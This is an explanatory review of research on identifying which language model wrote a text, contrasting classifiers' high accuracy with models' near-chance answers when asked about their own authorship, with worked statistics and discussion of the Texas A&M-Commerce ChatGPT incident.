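# Why language models' texts can be traced by classifiers but often not by the models that wrote them

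## The two tests and the terms needed to compare them

Large language models are programs that generate text, and each has its own habits of wording, layout and content. Attributing a text to a model means using these habits to identify which model wrote it. Researchers have tried two ways of doing this. One is to train a classifier, a separate program, on texts labelled with their authors and then test it on texts it has not seen. The other is to ask a language model, often the one that wrote the text, a question in ordinary words about who wrote it.

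The classifier scored far above chance, while the language models scored barely above it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written a text. It was right for 97.1% of unseen texts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models to pick the author of each text from a list of ten names that included their own. They were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

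These numbers come from different texts and models. The classifier worked on chat answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that generation, while Bai and colleagues used stories, explanations and opinion essays by later systems such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The exact difference between the two figures is therefore not a meaningful measure, but it is large enough to need explaining.

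The 10% also reflects the models available at the time. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the newest models (Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) name the right developer for about 98% or more of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with no list to choose from. They still usually fail to name the exact model. Fable 5.2, the best of the three, got it right for 10.7% of texts by 34 models.

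### What happens when someone asks "did you write this?"

In May 2023 an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. NBC 5's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments* reported his statement that he had tested each paper twice and that ChatGPT's answer was yes for every one. WFAA's *Texas A&M University-Commerce investigating* reported that his email to the class set a grade of zero for any student whose paper got a yes both times. The university later stated that nobody had failed or missed graduation over the matter, that it had cleared several students, and that one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course. By August, Fortune (2023) had reported that most of the class was cleared.

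The instructor's inference was natural, because a person who wrote an essay last week usually remembers doing so. A language model has no such memory. Training fixes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and writing an essay for one user doesn't change them. The model has access to the essay only while it is in the current input, and a new conversation starts without it. n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, calls this a lack of "episodic memory". *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of what models know about themselves, calls the task of recognising one's own text without such memory "amnesic authorship attribution". Some chat products save notes or old transcripts and add them to the input, but a correct answer looked up in such a record would not show whether the model can recognise its own style.

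So the model has to infer authorship from the pasted text, much as a stranger would. It does this in a fixed order of steps, which Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, sets out for readers from psychology:

1. The program splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. In each of several dozen layers it computes an activation for every token, a long list of numbers that serves as the model's internal state at that position. The activation at one position can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones.
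3. The activation at the last position, after the final layer, yields a probability for every possible next token, and the answer ("yes", say) comes from those probabilities.

If the question follows the essay, information about the essay can reach the answer only through the later positions, which hold the question and the cue to answer. The step by which information in the activations shapes the answer is called readout, and it can fail even when the activations contain the information.

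The model's response to the question also depends on its training, which has two phases. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token across very large text corpora, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by first training it to imitate example dialogues and then optimising it for answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Neither phase requires the model to learn which texts are its own.

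Researchers can examine a model's activations as well as its answers. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that is in effect a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers train it to predict some property of the input, such as its author. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the activations contain that information in an easily accessible form. This does not show that the model itself uses the information.

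They can also compute how unexpected a text is to a model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gives to each token in view of the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, since it drew the tokens from those same probabilities. This makes perplexity a plausible authorship cue, meaning any property whose frequency differs between authors. It is an imperfect one: a famous speech that the model saw many times in pretraining will also have low perplexity, and the model did not write it.

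OpenAI tells users not to rely on such answers at all. Its help page for teachers, *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, calls ChatGPT's replies to "did you write this [essay]?" "random". The replies in Commerce were probably not random, because random replies would have been a mix of "yes" and "no". An unbroken run of "yes" looks like a strong bias, which asking a second time does not correct.

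### Three questions that share one name

Researchers studying "self-recognition" mix up tasks that require different knowledge. In the coarsest task, a model must decide whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In a finer one, it must decide whether it wrote the text itself or another model did. In the naming task, it must name the author.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. *AwarenessBench*, for example, has a model continue the first 128 characters of a human text and pairs the result with the human continuation. A model that must pick out its own version can succeed by choosing the one that sounds like AI, without using anything that distinguishes its writing from other models'. Success on an own-versus-human task is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize its own style. Only an own-versus-other-model task tests that directly, and some models pass it. *The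 Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, distinguishes its own text from that of humans and other models with very high accuracy, often from a sentence or two.

To name the author of a text, a model must also connect the text's style with a label. In one reasoning trace that Bai and colleagues print, GPT-5 rules out "gpt-5", reasoning that OpenAI has not released it yet. A model in that position could recognise its own style perfectly and still never name itself. The 10% figure pools answers about all ten authors, so most of the errors behind it concern other models' texts. It measures how well models name authors in general, and is a poor measure of how well each recognises its own writing.

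An experimenter can also show the model one text and ask for a yes or no on whether the model wrote it (individual presentation), or show two and ask which one it wrote (paired presentation). The texts can appear in the user's message or as if they were the assistant's own earlier replies. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) varies both the number of texts shown and where they appear.

### How to score a judge

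Chance level is the score expected from guessing, and it depends on the task: 50% for a choice between two texts, 20% for five authors, 10% for ten. Scores on yes-or-no questions can be misleading. Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written each of 1,000 texts, of which 100 were its own. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time without recognising any of its own texts.

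Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, avoids this problem by counting hits and false alarms separately. A hit is a text the judge wrote and claims as its own, and a false alarm is a text by another author that the judge claims as its own. The judges below are hypothetical, but the numbers of texts match those in that experiment.

| Judge | Hits (of 100 own texts) | False alarms (of 900 others) | Accuracy | AUC |
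|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0.50 |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| Informed and cautious | 50 | 45 | 90.5% | 0.88 |
| Informed and eager | 95 | 450 | 54.5% | 0.88 |
| Inverted | 5 | 450 | 45.5% | 0.12 |

Accuracy on an unbalanced set is nearly useless for measuring how much a judge knows. The cautious judge and the eager judge know the same amount and differ only in how much evidence they require before saying "yes", yet the cautious judge is 90.5% accurate and the eager one 54.5%. The judge who knows nothing and always says "no" is almost as accurate as the cautious one.

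AUC repairs this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen own text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text by someone else, where the score might be the model's log-probability for "yes" minus that for "no". A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The AUC values in the table assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width for own and other texts.) Sensitivity is the same idea in other units. Writing H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve,

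sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)].

Both informed judges have a d′ of about 1.64. The cautious judge's criterion is +0.82 and the eager judge's is −0.82, where a positive value means the judge leans towards "no". When a model gives graded scores, d′ can also be computed from the AUC as √2 · z(AUC), as Laubrock does.

Real models sometimes behave like the inverted judge. A general reluctance to say "yes" lowers every text's score without changing their order, so it cannot push the AUC below 0.5. A judge with an AUC of 0.12 distinguishes the texts but usually ranks them the wrong way round. Laubrock reports this pattern when models judge whether German texts were written by an AI or a human. Linear probes separated the two classes well in six open-weight models, but the models' answers often ranked human texts as more AI-like.

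### Three explanations and what each predicts

The model may lack knowledge of its own style, which would be unsurprising because its pretraining data ends before it has written anything. A result from Desai and colleagues fits this explanation. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts by 24 models released in 2026. If missing knowledge is the problem, rewording the question should not help, but labelled examples should help a lot, and should teach the model to recognize another model's texts about as easily as its own. Probe results are harder to interpret, because a probe learns from labels and can separate two authors' texts using the activations of a model that has no information about which author it is. A probe's success is evidence against missing knowledge only if it exceeds what a classifier could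 achieve from the words alone, or if something in the activations distinguishes the model's own text from texts by authors the probe never trained on.

Alternatively, the model may encode a usable signal but not draw on it when answering. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. A model's next-token probabilities are more concentrated after it reads its own text than after it reads another model's, so its processing differs between the two cases, whatever it answers. If this account is right, probes should clearly beat the spoken answers, and rewording the question should close little of the gap. A modest amount of fine-tuning on labelled examples should quickly improve the answers while leaving the probe results about the same, because the training only has to connect the existing signal to the answer. Labelled examples in the prompt might do the same,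 if they can affect that connection.

The remaining possibility is that the question is at fault. A yes-or-no format may let a strong criterion hide real sensitivity, or the model may not know the name it has to pick. Probes should succeed where answers fail in this case too, so they cannot distinguish a bad question from an unused signal. Changing the prompt can distinguish them. If the question is at fault, a better one should recover most of the lost accuracy with no labelled examples, and adding examples should then help little. Bai and colleagues told the models that the author was one of ten listed systems, and this barely changed the scores. That is a weak test for the naming task, where the models already had the list, but a more informative one for the yes-or-no task, where the list was new.

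Labelled examples are the hardest of the three kinds of evidence to interpret, because they both supply knowledge and clarify the question. n8programs, with funding from Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, gave GPT-4 four human and four AI passages with their labels. GPT-4's accuracy at telling AI text from human text rose from 52% to 85%. n8programs interprets this as a sign that GPT-4's pretraining data contained too little AI text. But the same increase would occur if GPT-4 already represented the difference and the examples showed it which label went with which kind of text. GPT-4's activations might show which explanation is right, but outside researchers can't examine them because OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

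## How a trained classifier tells models' texts apart

Sun and colleagues' classifier, which scored 97.1% on five chat models, learned from 50,000 labelled texts, 10,000 from each model, far more than the eight labelled passages in the prompt that helped GPT-4. Their experiments show what kinds of cue distinguish the models' texts and how many labelled examples a classifier needs to make full use of them.

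### From prompts to a score

Sun and colleagues sent the same prompts to every model they compared, so differences between the models' texts could not come from differences in the prompts. They collected 11,000 texts per model, trained the classifier on 10,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. If two models' texts came from the same probability distribution, no classifier could do better than guessing, so accuracy above chance measures how far the distributions differ.

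The study covered three groups of models. The chat group contained GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The instruct group contained four small post-trained models with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The third group contained the base versions of those four. The chat and instruct models answered prompts from a collection of dialogues. Base models continue a text instead of answering a request, so they received prompts from a pretraining corpus.

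The classifier started from an embedding model, a program that turns a text into lists of numbers representing it. Sun and colleagues gave it the first 512 tokens of each text, averaged the numbers over the tokens, and added a linear layer with one output per candidate author. The author with the highest output is the prediction. They then trained this layer together with a small set of extra weights inside the embedding model, going through the training texts three times. (A linear probe trains only such a layer and leaves the model beneath it unchanged.)

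The classifier correctly identified which model wrote 96.3% of the instruct models' texts, almost as high a share as for the chat models, and 87.3% of the base models' texts. Random guessing among four models would be right 25% of the time. The hardest pair to tell apart was the base versions of Llama and Qwen, at 81.7% accuracy, which rose to 97.8% for their post-trained versions. The base models also had different prompts and sampling settings, which could account for some of the difference, but the results suggest that post-training adds much of what makes a model's writing recognisable. A classifier could also tell Qwen2.5 7B's texts from those of its base version 96.8% of the time.

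Accuracy was lower for closely related models. A classifier choosing among four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% from guessing. In pairwise tests, the 14B and 32B versions were the hardest to tell apart (63.1%).

Accuracy was lower still when a single model wrote all the texts and only the sampling method changed, which is the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. One rule always takes the most probable token, while others draw at random with various restrictions. For texts by Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier told pairs of such methods apart 50.0% to 59.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It did better with five settings of temperature, which controls how random the draw is, identifying the right one 37.9% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. Sun and colleagues call this only marginally better than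 chance, which understates a result nearly twice the chance level. Still, the classifier depends far more on which model produced the probabilities than on how the program drew from them.

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on the instruct models' answers to one of four prompt collections and tested each one on the other three. The lowest accuracy was 88.3%, so the classifiers had not just memorised the topics of their training prompts. A classifier trained on mostly synthetic dialogues scored 92.4% on answers to real users' requests.

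The classifier needed many training examples. With 10 samples, its accuracy on the four instruct models was 40.3%, and accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 samples. Guessing among four models would be right 25% of the time, not the 20% that Sun and colleagues give as chance, so the gain over chance with 10 samples was about 15 points. A model asked who wrote a pasted essay usually gets no labelled examples.

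### How weak cues add up

A classifier can tell models' texts apart even when no model has a telltale word. Suppose two models differ only in how often they choose between two phrasings. Wherever a sentence allows either one, model A picks the first 60% of the time and model B picks it 40% of the time. Someone who sees a single choice and guesses A whenever the first phrasing appears will be right 60% of the time.

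With more choices, the same person can guess the author from whichever phrasing appears more often. If the choices are independent, this guess is right 73% of the time with 9 choices, 85% with 25 and about 97% with 100. Accuracy rises because the expected gap between the two counts grows in proportion to the number of choices, while random variation grows only with its square root. In 100 choices, model A uses the first phrasing 60 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9, so a count of 50 or fewer is at least two standard deviations below the average.

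The same calculation works in odds. Each first phrasing multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each second phrasing divides them by 1.5. If k of n choices are first phrasings,

ln(odds for A) = (2k − n) · ln 1.5.

Although each choice is weak evidence on its own, a text with 60 first phrasings out of 100 gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, if A and B were equally likely to have written it to begin with.

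Choices within a real text are correlated, because a formal opening tends to bring formal wording throughout. If any two choices have a correlation of just 0.05, the count from 100 choices is about as reliable as one from 100/(1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 17 independent choices, and the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Additional text therefore helps less and less. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which accuracy rose as the classifier read more of each text and began to level off beyond 256 tokens. A real classifier makes up for correlated cues by using thousands of different ones and giving the informative ones more weight.

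Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, adds up cues in this way. Sun and colleagues applied it to counts of single words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those that appear in most texts. It identified the author of 85.5% of the chat models' texts and 83.7% of the instruct models'. The much larger embedding model scored 95.1% and 93.8% on the same texts without punctuation or formatting. So a program that only counts words and adds up weights can achieve most of the larger model's accuracy.

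Before language models existed, researchers had long used word frequencies to work out which person wrote a text. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, treated each model as one more author. They counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) and gave the counts to a classifier made of many small decision trees. Its average F1 was 0.91 on a dataset of texts by humans, ChatGPT and Claude, and 0.94 on a dataset of texts by humans, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, an earlier Google model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of an author's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that author.

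McGovern and colleagues also found that Llama models of different sizes used the parts of speech in nearly the same proportions, which fits the difficulty of telling the Qwen sizes apart. Their word "fingerprint" is a little misleading, because these frequencies change with further training and take a few hundred words to measure, while a human fingerprint is practically permanent and a single print can identify a person. The texts they studied were about 300 to 500 words long, and they discouraged teachers from trusting any classifier's result on a single text.

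### Where the cues are

To find the cues the classifier uses, Sun and colleagues first changed the instructions to the models. When they asked the instruct models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists, bold type or other formatting lowered it to 91.4%, so neither length nor formatting can explain most of the accuracy.

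Classifiers given only the first token of each text were still about 50% accurate on both the chat and the instruct models, because the models tended to open their replies differently. In the examples, GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to refer back to the prompt with "Based on the text" or "According to the text". These openings are unusually strong cues, but they are specific to an assistant replying to someone, and an essay with its first line removed would not have them.

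Next, they altered finished texts and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. GPT-4o mini rewrote the texts for the last three alterations in the table below.

| Version of the texts | Chat (5 models) | Instruct (4 models) | Base (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Same, with words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
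| Same, with letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, other text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

(For the three kinds of rewriting, Sun and colleagues give 97.8% as the unaltered score for chat models; everywhere else they give 97.1%.)

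Putting the words in random order lowers the chat classifier's accuracy by only about six points, so a large part of the signal comes from which words a model uses. These include very common words such as "the", "and", "to" and "of", which Claude used much less often than the other chat models did. When the letters are scrambled, the words themselves are lost and the classifier loses most of its accuracy.

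From layout alone, with every word blanked out, the classifier identifies the author of 73.1% of the chat texts. Yet removing layout and punctuation lowers accuracy by only two points, because the cues overlap and the classifier does nearly as well with the others. The table therefore doesn't divide the signal into shares, and a small drop after removing a cue doesn't show that the cue was weak.

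The classifier's accuracy stays above 90% after another model has reworded or translated the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because a paraphrase or translation can also preserve the order of the points, the amount of detail, the approximate length and perhaps the lists and headings. Summaries lose most of these along with some of the content, and accuracy drops to 58%. It is safer to conclude that the models differ in what they include and how they arrange it, as well as in their wording.

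The new classifiers also learned from paraphrased examples, which a detector in ordinary use may not have. McGovern and colleagues report that the F1 of their counting method for detecting AI text fell from 0.992 to 0.761 after a program called DIPPER paraphrased the texts. The two findings are compatible because paraphrasing can spoil the cues that a detector has already learned and leave others that a new classifier can find.

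Language models can describe some of these differences. Sun and colleagues took 35 pairs of answers by two models, labelled them only as distribution 1 or distribution 2, and asked GPT-4o how the distributions differed. When the answers came from GPT-4o and Claude, it described one set as detailed and heavily formatted and the other as concise and plain. Claude, Grok and Gemini gave similar descriptions when they were the judges. This task was much easier than attributing a text, because the answers were already sorted into two groups, but it shows that a model can notice some of the cues without being specially trained to.

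### Newer models and lighter edits

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones might write more alike. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Who's Behind the Text?*. They gave the same prompts to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small and Llama 3 70B, and asked for 90 to 220 words of continuous prose without headings or lists. Sun and colleagues' method, retrained on about 30,000 texts per model, correctly identified which model wrote a new text 99.56% of the time.

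Two features of the test made the texts easier to tell apart. The five models come from different companies and, in some cases, different generations, so no two are closely related. Their texts also differed in length despite the common limit. Across all the versions in the dataset, Mistral's texts averaged 162 words and Claude's 199. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the styles of major models have merged.

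A classifier's training on one version of a model carries over only partly to the next. Ko and colleagues kept the same five model families as the possible answers but tested on later models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on kinds of text absent from training (patent abstracts and forum questions), and on later models' texts of those kinds. They compared the existing method with their own, ATLAS.

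| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same models, same kinds of text | 99.56% | 99.72% |
| Same models, new kinds of text | 95.04% | 97.97% |
| Later models, same kinds of text | 71.98% | 84.30% |
| Later models, new kinds of text | 65.27% | 74.27% |

ATLAS adapts one small language model separately to each family's texts, which gives five versions of it, instead of training a program to choose among labels. It then measures how probable each token of an unknown text is under each version and attributes the text to the family whose version predicts it best. ATLAS also limits how much any one token can count, so that a few very surprising words cannot determine the result. In a test of the method's parts, this limit alone raised accuracy on later models from 78.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that many small cues are more reliable after an update than a few large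 ones.

A change of model hurts a classifier's performance more than a change of subject, and McGovern and colleagues had found the same two years earlier. Their detectors of AI text did about as well on unfamiliar domains as on familiar ones, but missed many more texts when these came from a model not covered in training. This bears on the explanation that models lack knowledge of their own style. A model trained on its predecessors' writing but none of its own is somewhat like a classifier tested on a later version of a model it was trained to identify. What the model learned from its predecessors' writing would help, but much less than examples of its own would.

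Cues such as word choice can go out of date quickly. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, found that newer models have dropped "delve" and "intricate", which people once treated as signs of ChatGPT. Desai and colleagues collected the reasons that three of the newest models gave when they correctly named the company behind a text. Many concerned punctuation: curly quotation marks and no comma before the final "and" for GPT; spaces around dashes for Claude; and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks for Gemini. It is unknown whether these habits determined the models' answers.

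Accuracy falls much further when a model edits a text instead of writing one. Geng and colleagues took 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had several models polish each one. They then used Sun and colleagues' published code to train classifiers to identify which of four models had polished an abstract. For GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was between 57% and 66%, depending on the prompt and the classifier. For older models from the same four companies, it was between 69% and 79%. Guessing would give 25%. The reported accuracies are slightly inflated because each is the best result from several training settings, as measured on the test texts.

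The gap between 97% and 60% has several causes. The four-way tests used older and weaker embedding models, which scored about five to seven points lower on chat texts in Sun and colleagues' own comparison. In a harder task with seven classes, one of them human abstracts, the three weaker embedding models reached 56% to 61%, while the one Sun and colleagues preferred reached 72.6%. (It still attributed 16% of the human abstracts to a model.) The four-way tests also had much less training data. The editing task probably matters too. A model that polishes an abstract keeps its content, its order and most of its terminology, so it makes far fewer choices than a model that writes from scratch. Fewer choices lower the classifier's accuracy, as the calculation with the two phrasings shows.

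Geng and colleagues suggest that the lower scores for newer models may reflect their texts becoming more alike, but their results for pairs of models don't show a general convergence. Accuracy in separating DeepSeek from Claude fell from 86–93% for the older versions to 59–77% for the newer ones, while accuracy in separating DeepSeek from Gemini rose from 70–77% to 78–88%. Lighter editing could also explain part of the lower scores, since the newer models' abstracts shared more wording with the originals.

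### Borrowed styles

A classifier of this kind has to choose an author from its list, even when the true author is not on it, so its answer means only that the named model is the closest match available. When Sun and colleagues gave Grok-2's answers to a classifier trained without any texts by Grok-2, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

Models often write alike because of how they were trained. When a developer trains one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation, the second model picks up the first one's habits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier then told the two initially identical copies apart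 98.9% of the time. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) examined about three million texts by 12 models and by people. Its classifiers mainly confused related models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though these two shared few words. Inherited habits may explain some of these mistakes.

Ko and colleagues used a version of ATLAS to look for such borrowing. For six public models whose makers had disclosed the source of their training texts, it matched between 63% and 94% of each model's output to the right source. It also matched 85% of texts by Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. But this version of ATLAS was trained to recognize only GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it could not have answered "Moonshot". When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the developer without giving it a list, it answered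 Moonshot for 77% of K2.6's texts. K2.6's texts can therefore be closer to Claude's than to GPT's or Gemini's and still have cues of their own.

For Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, the open question gave a different result. Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude. Anthropic, a competitor, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and distillation would explain the result. A model may also name a famous company because it does not recognise the real one, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the open-weight texts that the three models credited to Claude. They make an exception for K3 because traits that also mark Claude's writing, such as dry wit, appear far more often in the explanations for K3's texts than in those for earlier Kimi models' texts. If K3 did acquire its style from Claude, the three models were roughly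 right about the source of the style, even though Claude did not write the texts.

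## What models answer when asked who wrote a text

When asked who wrote a text, language models in 2025 mostly picked a famous name, whoever the author was, whereas a trained classifier picks the closest match on its list. Bai and colleagues tested ten models, which named the right author 10 to 11% of the time. They also asked each model whether it had written each text, and then looked for reasons why the answers were so poor.

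The ten models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, and four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on everyday subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. With one prompt, the model answered the question "Did you generate this text?", and with the other, it chose which of ten listed models had most likely generated the text. Neither prompt included labelled examples or the number of texts each model had written.

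### Yes or no

With only 100 of the 1,000 texts its own, a model scores 90% by always answering "no", and none of the ten did better. Their mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and a judge with no knowledge at all can reach either score. If it answers "yes" at random to a share r of the texts, its expected accuracy is

0.1·r + 0.9·(1 − r) = 0.9 − 0.8r.

Ten such judges would average 82.1% if they said "yes" to about 10% of the texts, and 72.3% if they said "yes" to about 22%. So the accuracies mostly reflect how often the models said "yes".

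Bai and colleagues call the lower score on long texts counterintuitive, because a longer text contains more cues. Much of the drop may come from a single model. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, and a model can score that low only if it says it wrote at least 786 of the 1,000 texts. Only Gemini answered "yes" most of the time, so the score must be Gemini's. If Gemini was 80% accurate on the short texts, its switch to mostly answering "yes" accounts for about seven of the ten points the mean fell.

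The F1 scores were below 30% for every model. The score expected from guessing depends partly on how often a model answers "yes". Bai and colleagues treat it as 10%, but a model that answers "yes" for every text would score 18.2%, so scores in the teens are not evidence that a model recognizes its own writing.

F1 scores between 18% and 30% could reflect some recognition. The hypothetical "informed and eager" judge would have an F1 of only 29.5% despite its AUC of 0.88, so a model that claims too many texts can score low even if it knows a fair amount about which ones it wrote. However, Bai and colleagues found that the models with the higher scores (GLM, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini) got them by claiming many texts regardless of who had written them. These models may recognize their own writing a little, but probably not much.

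GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never claimed a text, including the 100 they had written. GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts, so most of its claims were false. In one reasoning trace (the text that some models produce before answering), GPT-5 leans towards "no" because claiming authorship "without certainty isn't a good idea". A model that usually recognised its own texts but sometimes made mistakes would have the same reason to use a strict criterion, so almost constant "no" answers can't be used to measure sensitivity. Graded scores could be, but Bai and colleagues analysed only the answers. They also mention that developers may have deliberately trained commercial models not to recognise themselves, to keep them from appearing self-conscious.

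Some of the denials could result from the method. Bai and colleagues limited each reply to 50 tokens and counted it as a "yes" only if it contained that word. If the limit also covered hidden reasoning, a reasoning model could have used up its tokens before answering, and its empty reply would have counted as a "no".

GPT-5's denials, at least, don't depend on such a tight limit. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) allowed 2,000 tokens and asked five models whether they had written short solutions to Python programming problems. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 questions. It declined to answer 5 to 10% of them, typically explaining that it could not know.

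A third of the programs that each model judged were its own, so always answering "no" would give an accuracy of 66.7%. The models' accuracies ranged from 38% to 67%. Barkhordar and Thapa prefer balanced accuracy, which averages the share of its own programs that a model claims and the share of others' programs that it rejects. A model that can't tell its own programs from others' scores 50%, however often it answers "yes". Across five models and three sets of problems, balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%.

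Grok 4 Fast had the highest value. On one set of data-analysis problems, it labeled 89% of its own programs and 72% of the others as its own. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.64 for the hypothetical informed judges. Of the 15 results, only this one and another from Grok 4 Fast remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to have written at most 6% of the programs for any set of problems, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast claimed between 58% and 97%. Grok 4 was one of the models that denied authorship in Bai and colleagues' test. The models and texts differ, but the contrast suggests that how readily a company's models claim texts can vary.

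### The pull of famous names

Bai and colleagues report accuracies of 10.3% and 10.9% on the naming task, both close to the 10% expected from guessing. Their introduction gives the lower figure for short texts and the higher one for long texts, but their results section reverses them. The significance tests in their appendix match the introduction. The margins of error they report are those for 1,000 answers, although the models gave 10,000 for each set of texts, so a very slight real effect is possible.

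The ten models named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their answers for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, though GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 was an especially common answer, and Grok tended to name Claude. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves for the short texts, and only four for the long ones. For the long texts, 230 of the 10,000 answers named one of the six models that weren't GPT or Claude. Those six had written 600 of the long texts, and each of the ten models judged all of them, so at most 230 of these 6,000 judgements, or 3.8%, could have been right.

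A strong prior, meaning a confident belief about who wrote a text before reading it, can produce such answers. A reader with a strong prior can notice valid evidence and still give the same answer as one who noticed nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge believes two famous models are each 45% likely to be the author and eight others are each 1.25% likely. The true author is C, one of the eight, and the text's wording is 20 times as probable from C as from any other candidate. The judge updates its beliefs by multiplying each prior by the strength of the evidence for that candidate, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

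| Candidate | Belief before reading | Strength of evidence | Belief after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous model A | 45% | 1 | 36.4% |
| Famous model B | 45% | 1 | 36.4% |
| Model C, the true author | 1.25% | 20 | 20.2% |
| Seven others together | 8.75% | 1 | 7.1% |

The probability the judge assigns to C has risen sixteenfold, but the judge still names a famous model. Its answer would change only if the evidence favoured C over A by more than 45/1.25 = 36 to 1. In the earlier example of two phrasings, each choice shifted the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the text would need at least nine more of C's phrasings than of A's (1.5⁹ ≈ 38). If each model had a prior of 10%, one extra phrasing would be enough, and the 20-to-1 evidence would make C 69% likely.

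If the evidence were always this strong, the judge with the lopsided prior would be right about every text by A and B and wrong about all the others. On a set with the same number of texts from each of ten authors, it would score 20%, while a judge with equal priors would score 100%.

A prior of this kind makes some sense, because famous models probably write most of the AI text that people paste into a chat, and nothing in Bai and colleagues' prompts indicated that each of the ten models had written the same number of texts. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* avoids this problem in its yes-or-no question by telling the model that half of the texts are its own, but the model's scores on single texts are also fairly close to chance.

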